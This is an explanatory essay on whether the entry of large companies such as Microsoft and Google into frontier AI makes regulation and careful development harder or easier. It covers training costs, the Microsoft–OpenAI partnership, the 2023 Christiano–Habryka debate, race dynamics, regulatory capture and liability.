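# Do more large AI developers, such as Microsoft and Google, weaken AI regulation and careful development?

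## Who builds frontier AI, and how Microsoft and Google came to compete

A small group of companies, including Microsoft and Google, trains the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the world. Since early 2023, people who worry about the dangers of AI have disagreed about how the presence of such large companies affects the prospects for regulation and careful development. Some expect it to make both harder. Others expect large companies to accept rules that they can afford, and to fear an accident more than a start-up would. Much of the dispute depends on who these companies are, what they spend and how they came to compete.

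### Frontier models and their cost

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn from text and can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Capabilities advance quickly, so a company can fall behind the frontier if it doesn't keep improving its models.

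Developers build these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters) learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He regards most of the field's other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Those techniques make up the second stage, post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, work through hard problems and refuse dangerous requests.

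Log-perplexity is a simple measure for pretraining. A tester takes a text the model has never seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next. The score is the average of −log p over the text. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, records that Microsoft trained one base model, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 Nvidia processors at a single site, with about 30 trillion tokens in the main phase alone. *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (Exame, 2026) reports that Microsoft ran 16,000 processors for 38 days to train its successor. That is roughly 14.6 million processor-hours for one run, before any spending on experiments, staff, data or post-training. Costs are also rising. In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and so has an interest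 in the forecast, expects the computing power behind frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years. Few people in the industry plan for a fall. Costs on this scale keep the number of frontier developers small and push new laboratories towards companies that already own data centres.

### Safety investment and the rules around it

Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer devotes to finding and reducing the dangers of its models. It includes testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network, researching models that deceive their users, monitoring models after release, protecting their parameters from theft, and sometimes delaying a release. Nearly all of it slows development, since processors running safety tests are not available to train the next model.

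Safeguards can also reduce sales by turning away harmless customers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version.

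Outside pressure on developers comes in several forms, which people in the debate often confuse. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, allows fines. Officials can also press a company informally by asking it to delay a release or share a model for testing. The company then considers how its response could affect its contracts, export permissions and standing with the government. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces, so a company that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made such a commitment at the White House, promising to test their models before release.

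A common rule is a limit that binds every developer. Unilateral restraint means one developer slows down or adds precautions while its rivals remain free to carry on.

### Google's lead and OpenAI's answer

Google was the strongest company in AI research for most of the 2010s. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started in 2010. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

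Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, partly because some of them feared what might follow if Google, which owned DeepMind, reached very powerful AI first. OpenAI soon needed more computing power than donations could buy. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*) and supplied billions more in cloud computing over the following years. In return, Microsoft got exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, which gave it a way to catch up with Google without doing all the research itself.

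OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had described its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Microsoft and Google then both moved in a hurry. Within about three months, Microsoft had put billions more into OpenAI and built a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google had announced a chatbot of its own. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind.

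Google was already working on AI before 2023. It had the researchers, the chips and much of the science, but had lacked a commercial reason to rush. Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, told Semafor that Google as an organisation had not really paid attention to AI until about 2020. He was speaking as a competitor, but he was also a DeepMind founder who had worked at Google. After ChatGPT, the reward for being first looked far larger, and the competition became a race, meaning that each developer gained by going faster.

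Other developers also joined the competition. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic in 2021, and Google and Amazon later invested in it. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models in 2023. That year, Musk started xAI, and former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in Paris. DeepSeek also began work that year in China, where Alibaba and other technology companies were already training models.

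### Microsoft, from backer to rival

For several years Microsoft's position depended on its contract with OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and after that Microsoft risked losing access to later models.

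Microsoft could still train its own language models, and it did, without much success at first. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia processors. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the model ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, that an independent panel would check any declaration of AGI, and that its licence to OpenAI's models would run to 2032. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth some $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A cap on computing power would still apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it. The cap was far above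 the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so it can have done little to restrain Microsoft in the short run.

Within weeks, Suleyman said Microsoft therefore had to train frontier models "of all scales" with its own data and computing power (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI*). The company formed a superintelligence team that November, according to *MAI, and humanist superintelligence* (2026). Its leader, Ali Farhadi, has since told an interviewer that the long-term mission is self-sufficiency (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). A second revision of the deal, in April 2026, let Microsoft keep its licence to 2032 but ended its exclusivity and allowed OpenAI to sell through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026).

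Microsoft presented its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Microsoft's technical report, Microsoft AI (2026), calls the model competitive with others of similar size. Microsoft also ran 1,350 blind comparisons in which raters preferred the model to Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) gave a less favorable assessment based on the published benchmarks, placing the model roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from the previous year. Microsoft was therefore a serious developer in June 2026, but some distance behind the leading ones.

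The new base model in the October pretraining report, MAI-Base-2, narrowed that distance. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. On the day of the report, Suleyman told staff that it was stronger than the base model under OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. In public a month later, he was more careful. He gave a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text and put the model in the "same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that Microsoft used the same test and the same way of cutting text into tokens, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable, which is rare. He also warns that the measure doesn't capture anything that happens in post-training. OpenAI had by then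 trained a model with a better score, about 0.76, and Pachocki, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, dates the start of the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics to that model.

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced its own new models and the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Meta's latest models on its cloud platform, as Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026) reported. Microsoft still owns part of OpenAI, rents computers to it and resells its models, while also training competing ones. This complicates the argument of 2023, because at that time Microsoft mostly provided money and customers for another company's laboratory. It has been a frontier developer in its own right only since late 2025.

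### The field in December 2026

A large developer is a frontier developer that is, or belongs to, a very large company with other businesses. An independent lab is a company founded mainly to build AI. By that definition, Anthropic and OpenAI are still independent labs, even though investors value each of them more highly than most of the world's big corporations.

| Developer | Owner or main backers | Kind | Latest leading model (2026) |
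|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | Independent lab | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| Anthropic | Publicly traded since November 2026 | Independent lab | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) |
| Google | Alphabet | Large developer | Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon (November) |
| Microsoft | Publicly traded | Large developer | MAI Code 2 (November); MAI-Thinking-1 for reasoning (June) |
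| Meta | Publicly traded | Large developer | Muse Wonder (autumn) |
| xAI | SpaceX | Large developer | Grok 4.7 (autumn) |
| Amazon | Publicly traded | Large developer | Ergo (December) |
| Mistral (France) | Outside investors | Independent lab | Mistral Large 4 (October) |
| Alibaba (China) | Publicly traded | Large developer | Qwen4-Max (November) |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Outside investors | Independent lab | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) |
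| DeepSeek (China) | Founded by the hedge fund High-Flyer | Independent lab | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) |
| Z.ai (China) | Publicly traded | Independent lab | GLM-5.3 (autumn) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon just behind at 60.

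Meta is close to the leading developers by some measures. Its Muse Wonder ranked fourth overall on Arena (formerly LMArena) in the last week of November, according to ITHome's weekly Chinese-language summary, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena records which of two anonymous answers people prefer, which is an imperfect measure of ability, as OpenAI's absence from that top ten suggests.

The Chinese developers trail by varying distances. On the October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 32, though Kimi came first on one of the nine tests. Qwen4-Max, which appeared later, was ninth on Arena's ranking for web development. Tencent and Xiaomi also had models on that list. Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and Amazon appeared in neither top ten, and xAI's Grok 4.7 entered the web-development ranking at 29th. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, too late for any of these rankings.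 Three of the twelve companies certainly count as frontier developers, and most of the rest would count under a generous definition of "near" the frontier.

### Number, size and speed

When people say that the entry of Microsoft and Google made AI more dangerous, or safer, they may be referring to a change in the number of frontier developers, their size, or the speed of the race between them. Size here means the money, computing power and other businesses behind a developer. Speed means how fast the companies advance capabilities and how little time each takes between finishing a model and releasing it.

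In the history above, the number of AI developers, their size and the speed of the race did not always change together. When Google bought DeepMind, the number of independent developers fell by one and the lab gained a far richer owner. Microsoft's investment of billions in early 2023 greatly increased OpenAI's resources without adding a developer. The race sped up when Google responded that spring, though neither the number of developers nor Google's size changed. Mistral and DeepSeek added to the number of developers but were much smaller than Google. When xAI became part of SpaceX, an independent lab became a large developer and the number of developers stayed the same.

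Speed is the hardest of the three to attribute to any one company. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, which looks like the result of rivalry. But better chips and training methods would speed up progress even with a single developer, and Suleyman's thousandfold forecast is partly about hardware. The number of competitors is also hard to count, since Microsoft and OpenAI are two developers by any list but share technology, revenue and a cloud. Anyone arguing about "more large AI developers" therefore has to specify whether they mean number, size or speed, because a policy that reduces the number, such as allowing mergers, may well increase the size.

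## The case that more large developers make regulation and caution harder

In late January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researcher Paul Christiano defended some of his earlier work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Critics held that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano guessed that his years at OpenAI had shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

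Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He thought people had underestimated language models and would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He then suggested that the more important effect might be "more people entering the space".

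Habryka agreed. Apart from shorter timelines to AGI, his biggest worry about ChatGPT was the growing number of actors. With Microsoft and Google both "doubling down on AI", he thought regulation would probably have "a much harder time taking off". He also thought the two companies were much less careful than the leaders of the existing labs, which had so far kept a lot of independence. He said this was less an endorsement of the labs than a complaint about "very large moral-maze like institutions with tons of momentum", an allusion to Robert Jackall's study of how corporate managers learn to put their careers first. Another commenter replied that huge companies often favour costly rules because these hurt smaller competitors more.

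Habryka's comment makes claims about number, size and speed, and the claim about number is the weakest. Google was already in the field, Microsoft was still mainly OpenAI's backer, and the developers that started in 2023 were far smaller. But Google and Microsoft became willing to spend more and wanted results sooner. Fortune (2023) was already writing of an "arms race" on 11 January, when Microsoft was in talks to put up to $10 billion into OpenAI. An article in The Conversation on the same rivalry concluded that regulation was becoming more urgent, but this doesn't support Habryka's claim, because a law can be urgent and still easy to pass.

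Habryka didn't explain why regulation would be harder. Others have since argued for most of the missing reasons. The full argument consists of the six claims below, which are largely independent, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

| Claim | Depends mainly on | Does it hold with only two developers? | Must the newcomer be near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments must persuade or bind more parties | Number | Only weakly | Yes, unless the rule also covers weaker models |
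| Richer companies can lobby more | Size | Yes, even with one | No |
| Jobs, share prices and national prestige come to depend on AI | Size | Yes, even with one | No |
| More investment leaves lawmakers less time | Speed | Yes, even with one | No, if its money reaches a developer that is |
| One developer's restraint achieves less because others continue | Number, up to a point | Yes | Yes |
| The least careful developer sets the pace | Number and speed | Yes | Yes |

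### More parties to persuade or bind

Each new developer is another party that can refuse to accept limits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with labour markets and arms control, calls the number of actors "large and growing" and argues that none can coordinate AI development alone. It counts universities, nations and open-source communities as well as companies, so one more corporation adds little to the total.

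The claim also holds only if the developers' consent matters. Voluntary commitments need that consent, but Congress can pass a law without Microsoft's agreement, and a statute written for two companies can cover twelve with little extra work beyond hiring more inspectors.

The number of countries with AI developers matters more than the number of companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but argues that this is much harder across borders. Microsoft and Google are both American, so their commitment to AI did not increase the number of governments that would have to act. Mistral in Paris and DeepSeek in China did increase it, although both are much smaller than Google.

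### Lobbying, jobs and national prestige

Lobbying depends mainly on a developer's size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists can revise their scores after reading one another's comments. One panellist wrote that race dynamics "contribute directly to increased lobbying for deregulation" by providers of general-purpose AI, which the panellist called "behemoth transnational entities". This is one person's opinion, not a survey result. In a more hopeful comment, a panellist wrote that "a little bit of coordination" among developers could cool the race, since they will want to avoid an accident and the backlash after it.

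The lobbying claim holds only if extra money changes what legislators do and companies spend it against regulation rather than on getting rules that suit them. The money also has to be new. Microsoft and Google both lobbied on a large scale in Washington and Brussels long before ChatGPT, so their commitment to AI mostly gave them a reason to direct that lobbying at AI laws. Having more developers could even weaken lobbying. When one company helps to defeat a bill, its rivals benefit without paying, so a small developer has less reason to contribute than a very large one.

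A government may hesitate to restrict AI even if nobody lobbies it, because so much else depends on the industry. Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* made a similar point that September. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Anthropic (2026) cited a political shift towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth" as a reason for rewriting its safety policy.

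Dependence doesn't always protect an industry from regulation, though. Economies rely on banks and airlines, and governments regulate both heavily, partly for that reason. The claim holds only if officials believe that rules would make the country lose its lead, and this belief has more to do with foreign rivals than with the number of developers at home. Trump, for example, could have had the same worry about China if Microsoft had never trained a model.

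### Less time for lawmakers

The argument from shortened timelines is the only part of the case that anyone in the 2023 thread put numbers on. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI that year would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Counting other effects too, he estimated that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT.

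Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the money that followed ChatGPT to fund work aimed directly at AGI, and guessed that each such dollar counted three to five times as much as an average one. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so the multiplier explains a good part of their disagreement, and the small chance of a large effect explains much of the rest. Both said they were guessing. Another commenter doubted the investment totals, calculating that $50 billion a year from one technology company would mean hiring about 55,000 people, when these companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 in all. If the total were lower, the same $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

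These estimates are small compared with the time legislation takes. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and sixteen weeks is less than a tenth of that. However, the estimates cover only one product release. They leave out the far larger sums that Google, Microsoft, Meta and others committed in the following years, and nobody in the thread tried to estimate their effect.

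New investment harms regulation only if it brings dangerous capabilities forward by more than it brings forward an effective law. ChatGPT may well have brought both forward, and seven companies made their safety commitments at the White House less than eight months after its release. Christiano himself thought that an earlier "wakeup" of this kind was plausibly a good thing.

Christiano also argued that delay helps less than it seems to, because developers who hold back now can scale up faster later from a lower starting point, which makes the change more abrupt. He preferred a world in which training transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, and expected most useful safety work to come when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. This argument is reasonable for researchers but weaker for lawmakers, because a legislature can't easily fit three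 years of hearings, drafting and negotiation into the last six months.

By 2026 some heads of AI companies were making the timelines argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his later warning that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". He wanted companies to set common standards in the meantime, and thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

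A year or two is far more time than anyone in the 2023 thread thought had been lost because of ChatGPT. But Amodei's main explanation for the acceleration is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which one developer with enough computing power could do without any competitors. In his account, competitors matter because their presence puts any developer that slows down at a disadvantage.

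### Restraint while others continue

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of the second and pauses alone. The frontier stands still for at most four months before the second developer catches up and passes it. In general, a pause can delay the frontier only by the lead over the nearest rival that keeps going. A third developer, a year behind the leader, makes no difference while the second is still racing. If the first two agree to stop together, the third limits their joint pause to a year. One close rival is therefore enough to ensure that unilateral restraint achieves almost nothing, while a newcomer far behind mainly limits what the leaders could achieve by agreement.

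Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asks the US government to support international tools for slowing together. John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited in 2023 with building ChatGPT, signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate".

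Formal models lead to similar conclusions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms, each of which may fear that the other will press ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab becomes less willing to accept delay as the number of labs grows.

The claim depends on rivals carrying on when one developer is more cautious, but sometimes they follow its example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards as its models reached certain capability levels. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top".

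In February 2026 Anthropic nevertheless replaced its policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals, including ambiguous test results and a level of security that no company could reach without government help. The argument about rivals suits Anthropic because it leaves the company free to keep building, but it may still be correct.

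### The least careful developer

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, unsafe development is cheaper and quicker, so a developer that drops its precautions may win the race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fierce competition may also distort how other companies weigh the costs and benefits of responsible development, until models outpace safeguards across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

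A careless developer can cause an accident or lead others to cut their precautions to keep up. The chance of an accident grows with the number of developers. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 72% with twelve. These figures are only an illustration, because real developers copy one another and hire from the same pool of people, so their habits aren't independent. If only the most capable models are dangerous, a reckless developer far behind the frontier poses little danger.

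Even one rival can push a company to cut precautions. Homeland Security News Wire cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus, practically its only rival in large airliners. But rivals have reason to copy a careless developer only if it gains by its carelessness, for example because customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and not if its reckless release drives customers away.

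Habryka's version also assumes that Microsoft and Google are less careful than the labs that were already leading. The arithmetic above holds without that assumption, because even a very careful newcomer leaves the reckless developers as reckless as before. A newcomer can reduce the danger from them only by taking their customers or staff, buying them, or helping to bring about rules that bind them.

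## The case that large developers make regulation and caution easier

Large companies sometimes ask for rules and profit from them. In a 2023 reply to Habryka under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter thought that Microsoft and Google might prefer a regulatory scheme that slowed overall AI progress and secured their dominance. The commenter added that ChatGPT and the new image generators could alarm ordinary people enough to make regulation popular. The two companies' commitment to AI could then bring regulation closer even if neither cared much about safety.

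### Rules that large companies can afford

The reply relies on regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to their advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of this idea in 1971, arguing that an industry can profit from the state's powers to pay subsidies, fix prices and keep out new competitors.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a related strategy, in which a company raises its competitors' costs. This is more attractive than cutting prices to drive them out, because price cuts reduce the company's own revenue, while raising competitors' costs can be profitable even if they all stay in the market. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz) applies the idea to rules that interest groups seek from government.

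A rule raises rivals' costs most when much of the expense is fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with the size of the business. Suppose a licence requires lawyers, testers and security staff costing $50 million a year. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. *Regulating Big Tech makes them stronger, so they need competition instead*, an essay in The Economist about online platforms, calls a few hundred million dollars of compliance costs "a bargain" for a giant that no longer has to fear a growing rival.

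Licensing rules that shut out smaller companies would not necessarily slow AI down. A licence that Google can easily afford does little to slow Google. It slows overall progress only if the excluded companies would have made important advances, or if their absence lets the leaders relax. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) gives some support to the second possibility. It predicts that Microsoft and Google would use AI mainly to improve their existing products and protect their main businesses, so the technology might turn out "less revolutionary than it could be". The columnist saw this as a drawback of regulation, but someone who fears rapid progress could see it as a benefit. However, the columnist also describes the two companies as competing fiercely over chatbots, and keeping start-ups out would not end that competition.

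When another participant in the thread asked for precedents, the commenter passed on examples from ChatGPT, including drug companies defending patents, taxi companies lobbying against ride-sharing and telecoms companies lobbying against net neutrality. The taxi example fits the argument well, but the telecoms example counts against it because those companies were resisting a rule. None of the examples shows large companies accepting a rule that slowed their own most advanced work.

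American tobacco regulation is a better-documented but discouraging case. In 1999, while the industry was fighting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in court, an internal Philip Morris presentation described it as "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while its main American rivals opposed it. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?*, the law nominally grants wide powers but makes meaningful rules hard to issue. Officials must consider whether a rule is technically achievable and whether it could create demand for contraband, which gives companies grounds for years of lawsuits. The law also prevents states from setting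 their own product standards.

An AI law could fail in a similar way if it demanded licences, reports and compliance staff that only large companies can afford, but still allowed a licensed company to train a model that nobody knows how to control. Even a weak licensing law has some value, because an agency with inspectors and a list of training runs can tighten its rules later. This argument fails if the same law stops other governments from passing stronger ones, as the tobacco law stopped the states.

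### The 2023 dispute over motives

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that government should regulate powerful models. That month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency and for licences covering the most capable models and the data centres that run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed a licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

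Critics found a motive in a document that leaked on 4 May, in which an anonymous Google employee wrote that the company had "no moat", meaning no protection against competitors. Daily Maverick (2023) discussed the leak as a sign of the growing strength of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use and change. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said that the proposed licences would "crush" new entrants and "decimate" open-source providers, who could not possibly comply (R Street Institute, *How Google and Microsoft’s push for regulation could stifle competition*).

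The argument intensified after President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn, which set out plans for government testing guidelines. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy", according to Stars and Stripes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of protest, which the heads of Mistral, Replit and Shopify signed. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, thought that the large companies' lobbyists could shape the rules to disadvantage smaller ones and that exaggerated fears of human extinction were giving governments a pretext to regulate. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a tweet in which Altman supported rules for established companies working on powerful models and warned governments not to damage competition.

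The critics had interests of their own. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, points out that venture capitalists make money from AI start-ups and so benefit when there are no rules. Some critics, such as the investor Elad Gil, wrote that AI was an existential risk over decades, but that regulating it in 2023 would push the work abroad and favour the incumbents.

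Large companies and open-source developers were also less distinct than the dispute suggested. Much open-source work at the time depended on Llama, a model built by Meta, one of the largest companies in the field. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found in *Open (For Business)* that companies used "open" in confusing ways, often more as aspiration or marketing than as a technical description.

Google's opposition to a new licensing agency is hard to reconcile with the accusation that large companies want licences mainly to shut out smaller ones. Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reports that in comments to the US Commerce Department in June 2023 on how to hold AI developers to account, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for a new national agency to issue licences, while Google argued that existing agencies could oversee AI. Google wanted a central standards body to advise the regulators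 of each industry, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", according to Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*. If the accusation were right, Google should have wanted licences as much as Microsoft did. Microsoft had an additional reason to want them, since it rents out the kind of data centre that would need a licence.

A rule can be useful even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. A licence that required developers to show that their models could not help someone make a weapon would reduce the danger whatever Microsoft hoped to gain. The investors are probably right that rules would cost small companies proportionately more, but how much the rules would improve safety is a separate question.

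### More to lose from an accident

Large companies have more to lose in court than small ones, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and that a $100 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500 million, more than the precaution costs. But a company worth $2 billion can't pay more than $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million and it saves money by skipping the precaution. A company worth $500 billion could pay for all the damage, so its expected loss is the full $500 million and it has good reason to take the precaution. Economists call the small company's position the judgment-proof problem.

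This works only if courts hold developers responsible. In The New York Times' *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023), the columnist Ezra Klein warned lawmakers against exempting AI companies from responsibility for what their users do, as the law had done for social media platforms. A large company also has more money to spend on lobbying for such an exemption. The advantage of size disappears for the worst accidents, because no company could pay the damages for millions of deaths. It has also shrunk among the leading developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now worth more than most large corporations and have plenty to lose in court too.

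Concern for their reputations should make large developers careful even without the threat of lawsuits. Microsoft and Google provide software, search and advertising to billions of people, and a scandal in one product can hurt the others. The Economist concluded that the two companies had more to lose than open-source developers if the computer systems that had made them rich became unstable, and that safety and profit might for once coincide.

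Microsoft's record in 2023 is less reassuring. Its news site, MSN, published a travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and suggested going on an empty stomach. A few weeks later, Lazzaro reported that MSN had carried an apparently AI-generated obituary that called a dead basketball player "useless". Microsoft researchers also accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and private keys. These mistakes did Microsoft very little harm. They are poor evidence of how it would treat a model that could help to build a weapon, but they show that embarrassment is a weak deterrent for a company that can easily survive it.

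A company that is careful because an accident could damage its existing business will hurry when it expects a competitor to damage that business. Google kept its conversational model from the general public until ChatGPT, and then Microsoft's new Bing, threatened its search engine.

### Easier to inspect

Training a frontier model takes so many processors in one place that inspectors can locate the data centre. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a May 2023 policy proposal, describes the data centre west of Des Moines, Iowa, where OpenAI developed GPT-4. One supercomputer there had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. Microsoft proposed licences for training and deploying powerful models and separate licences for the data centres, with security checks before release and monitoring afterwards. It also wanted data-centre operators to know who their customers were, as banks must.

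A regulator can visit a dozen large data centres each year, but not thousands of small offices. However, the size of the data centre matters more than the size of the developer. OpenAI was an independent lab, and an inspector would have found its model in a Microsoft building. A large cloud company could check its customers without ever training a model of its own, so the argument supports large cloud companies more clearly than large developers.

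Models that anyone can download are much harder to police. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called open-source AI a "very troubling concept" in the interview for The Economist's column, which imagines such models in the hands of a hostile state or a teenage ransomware-maker. But the column traces the boom in these models to the leak of Meta's Llama in March 2023, and Meta's size and visibility did not help inspectors after the leak.

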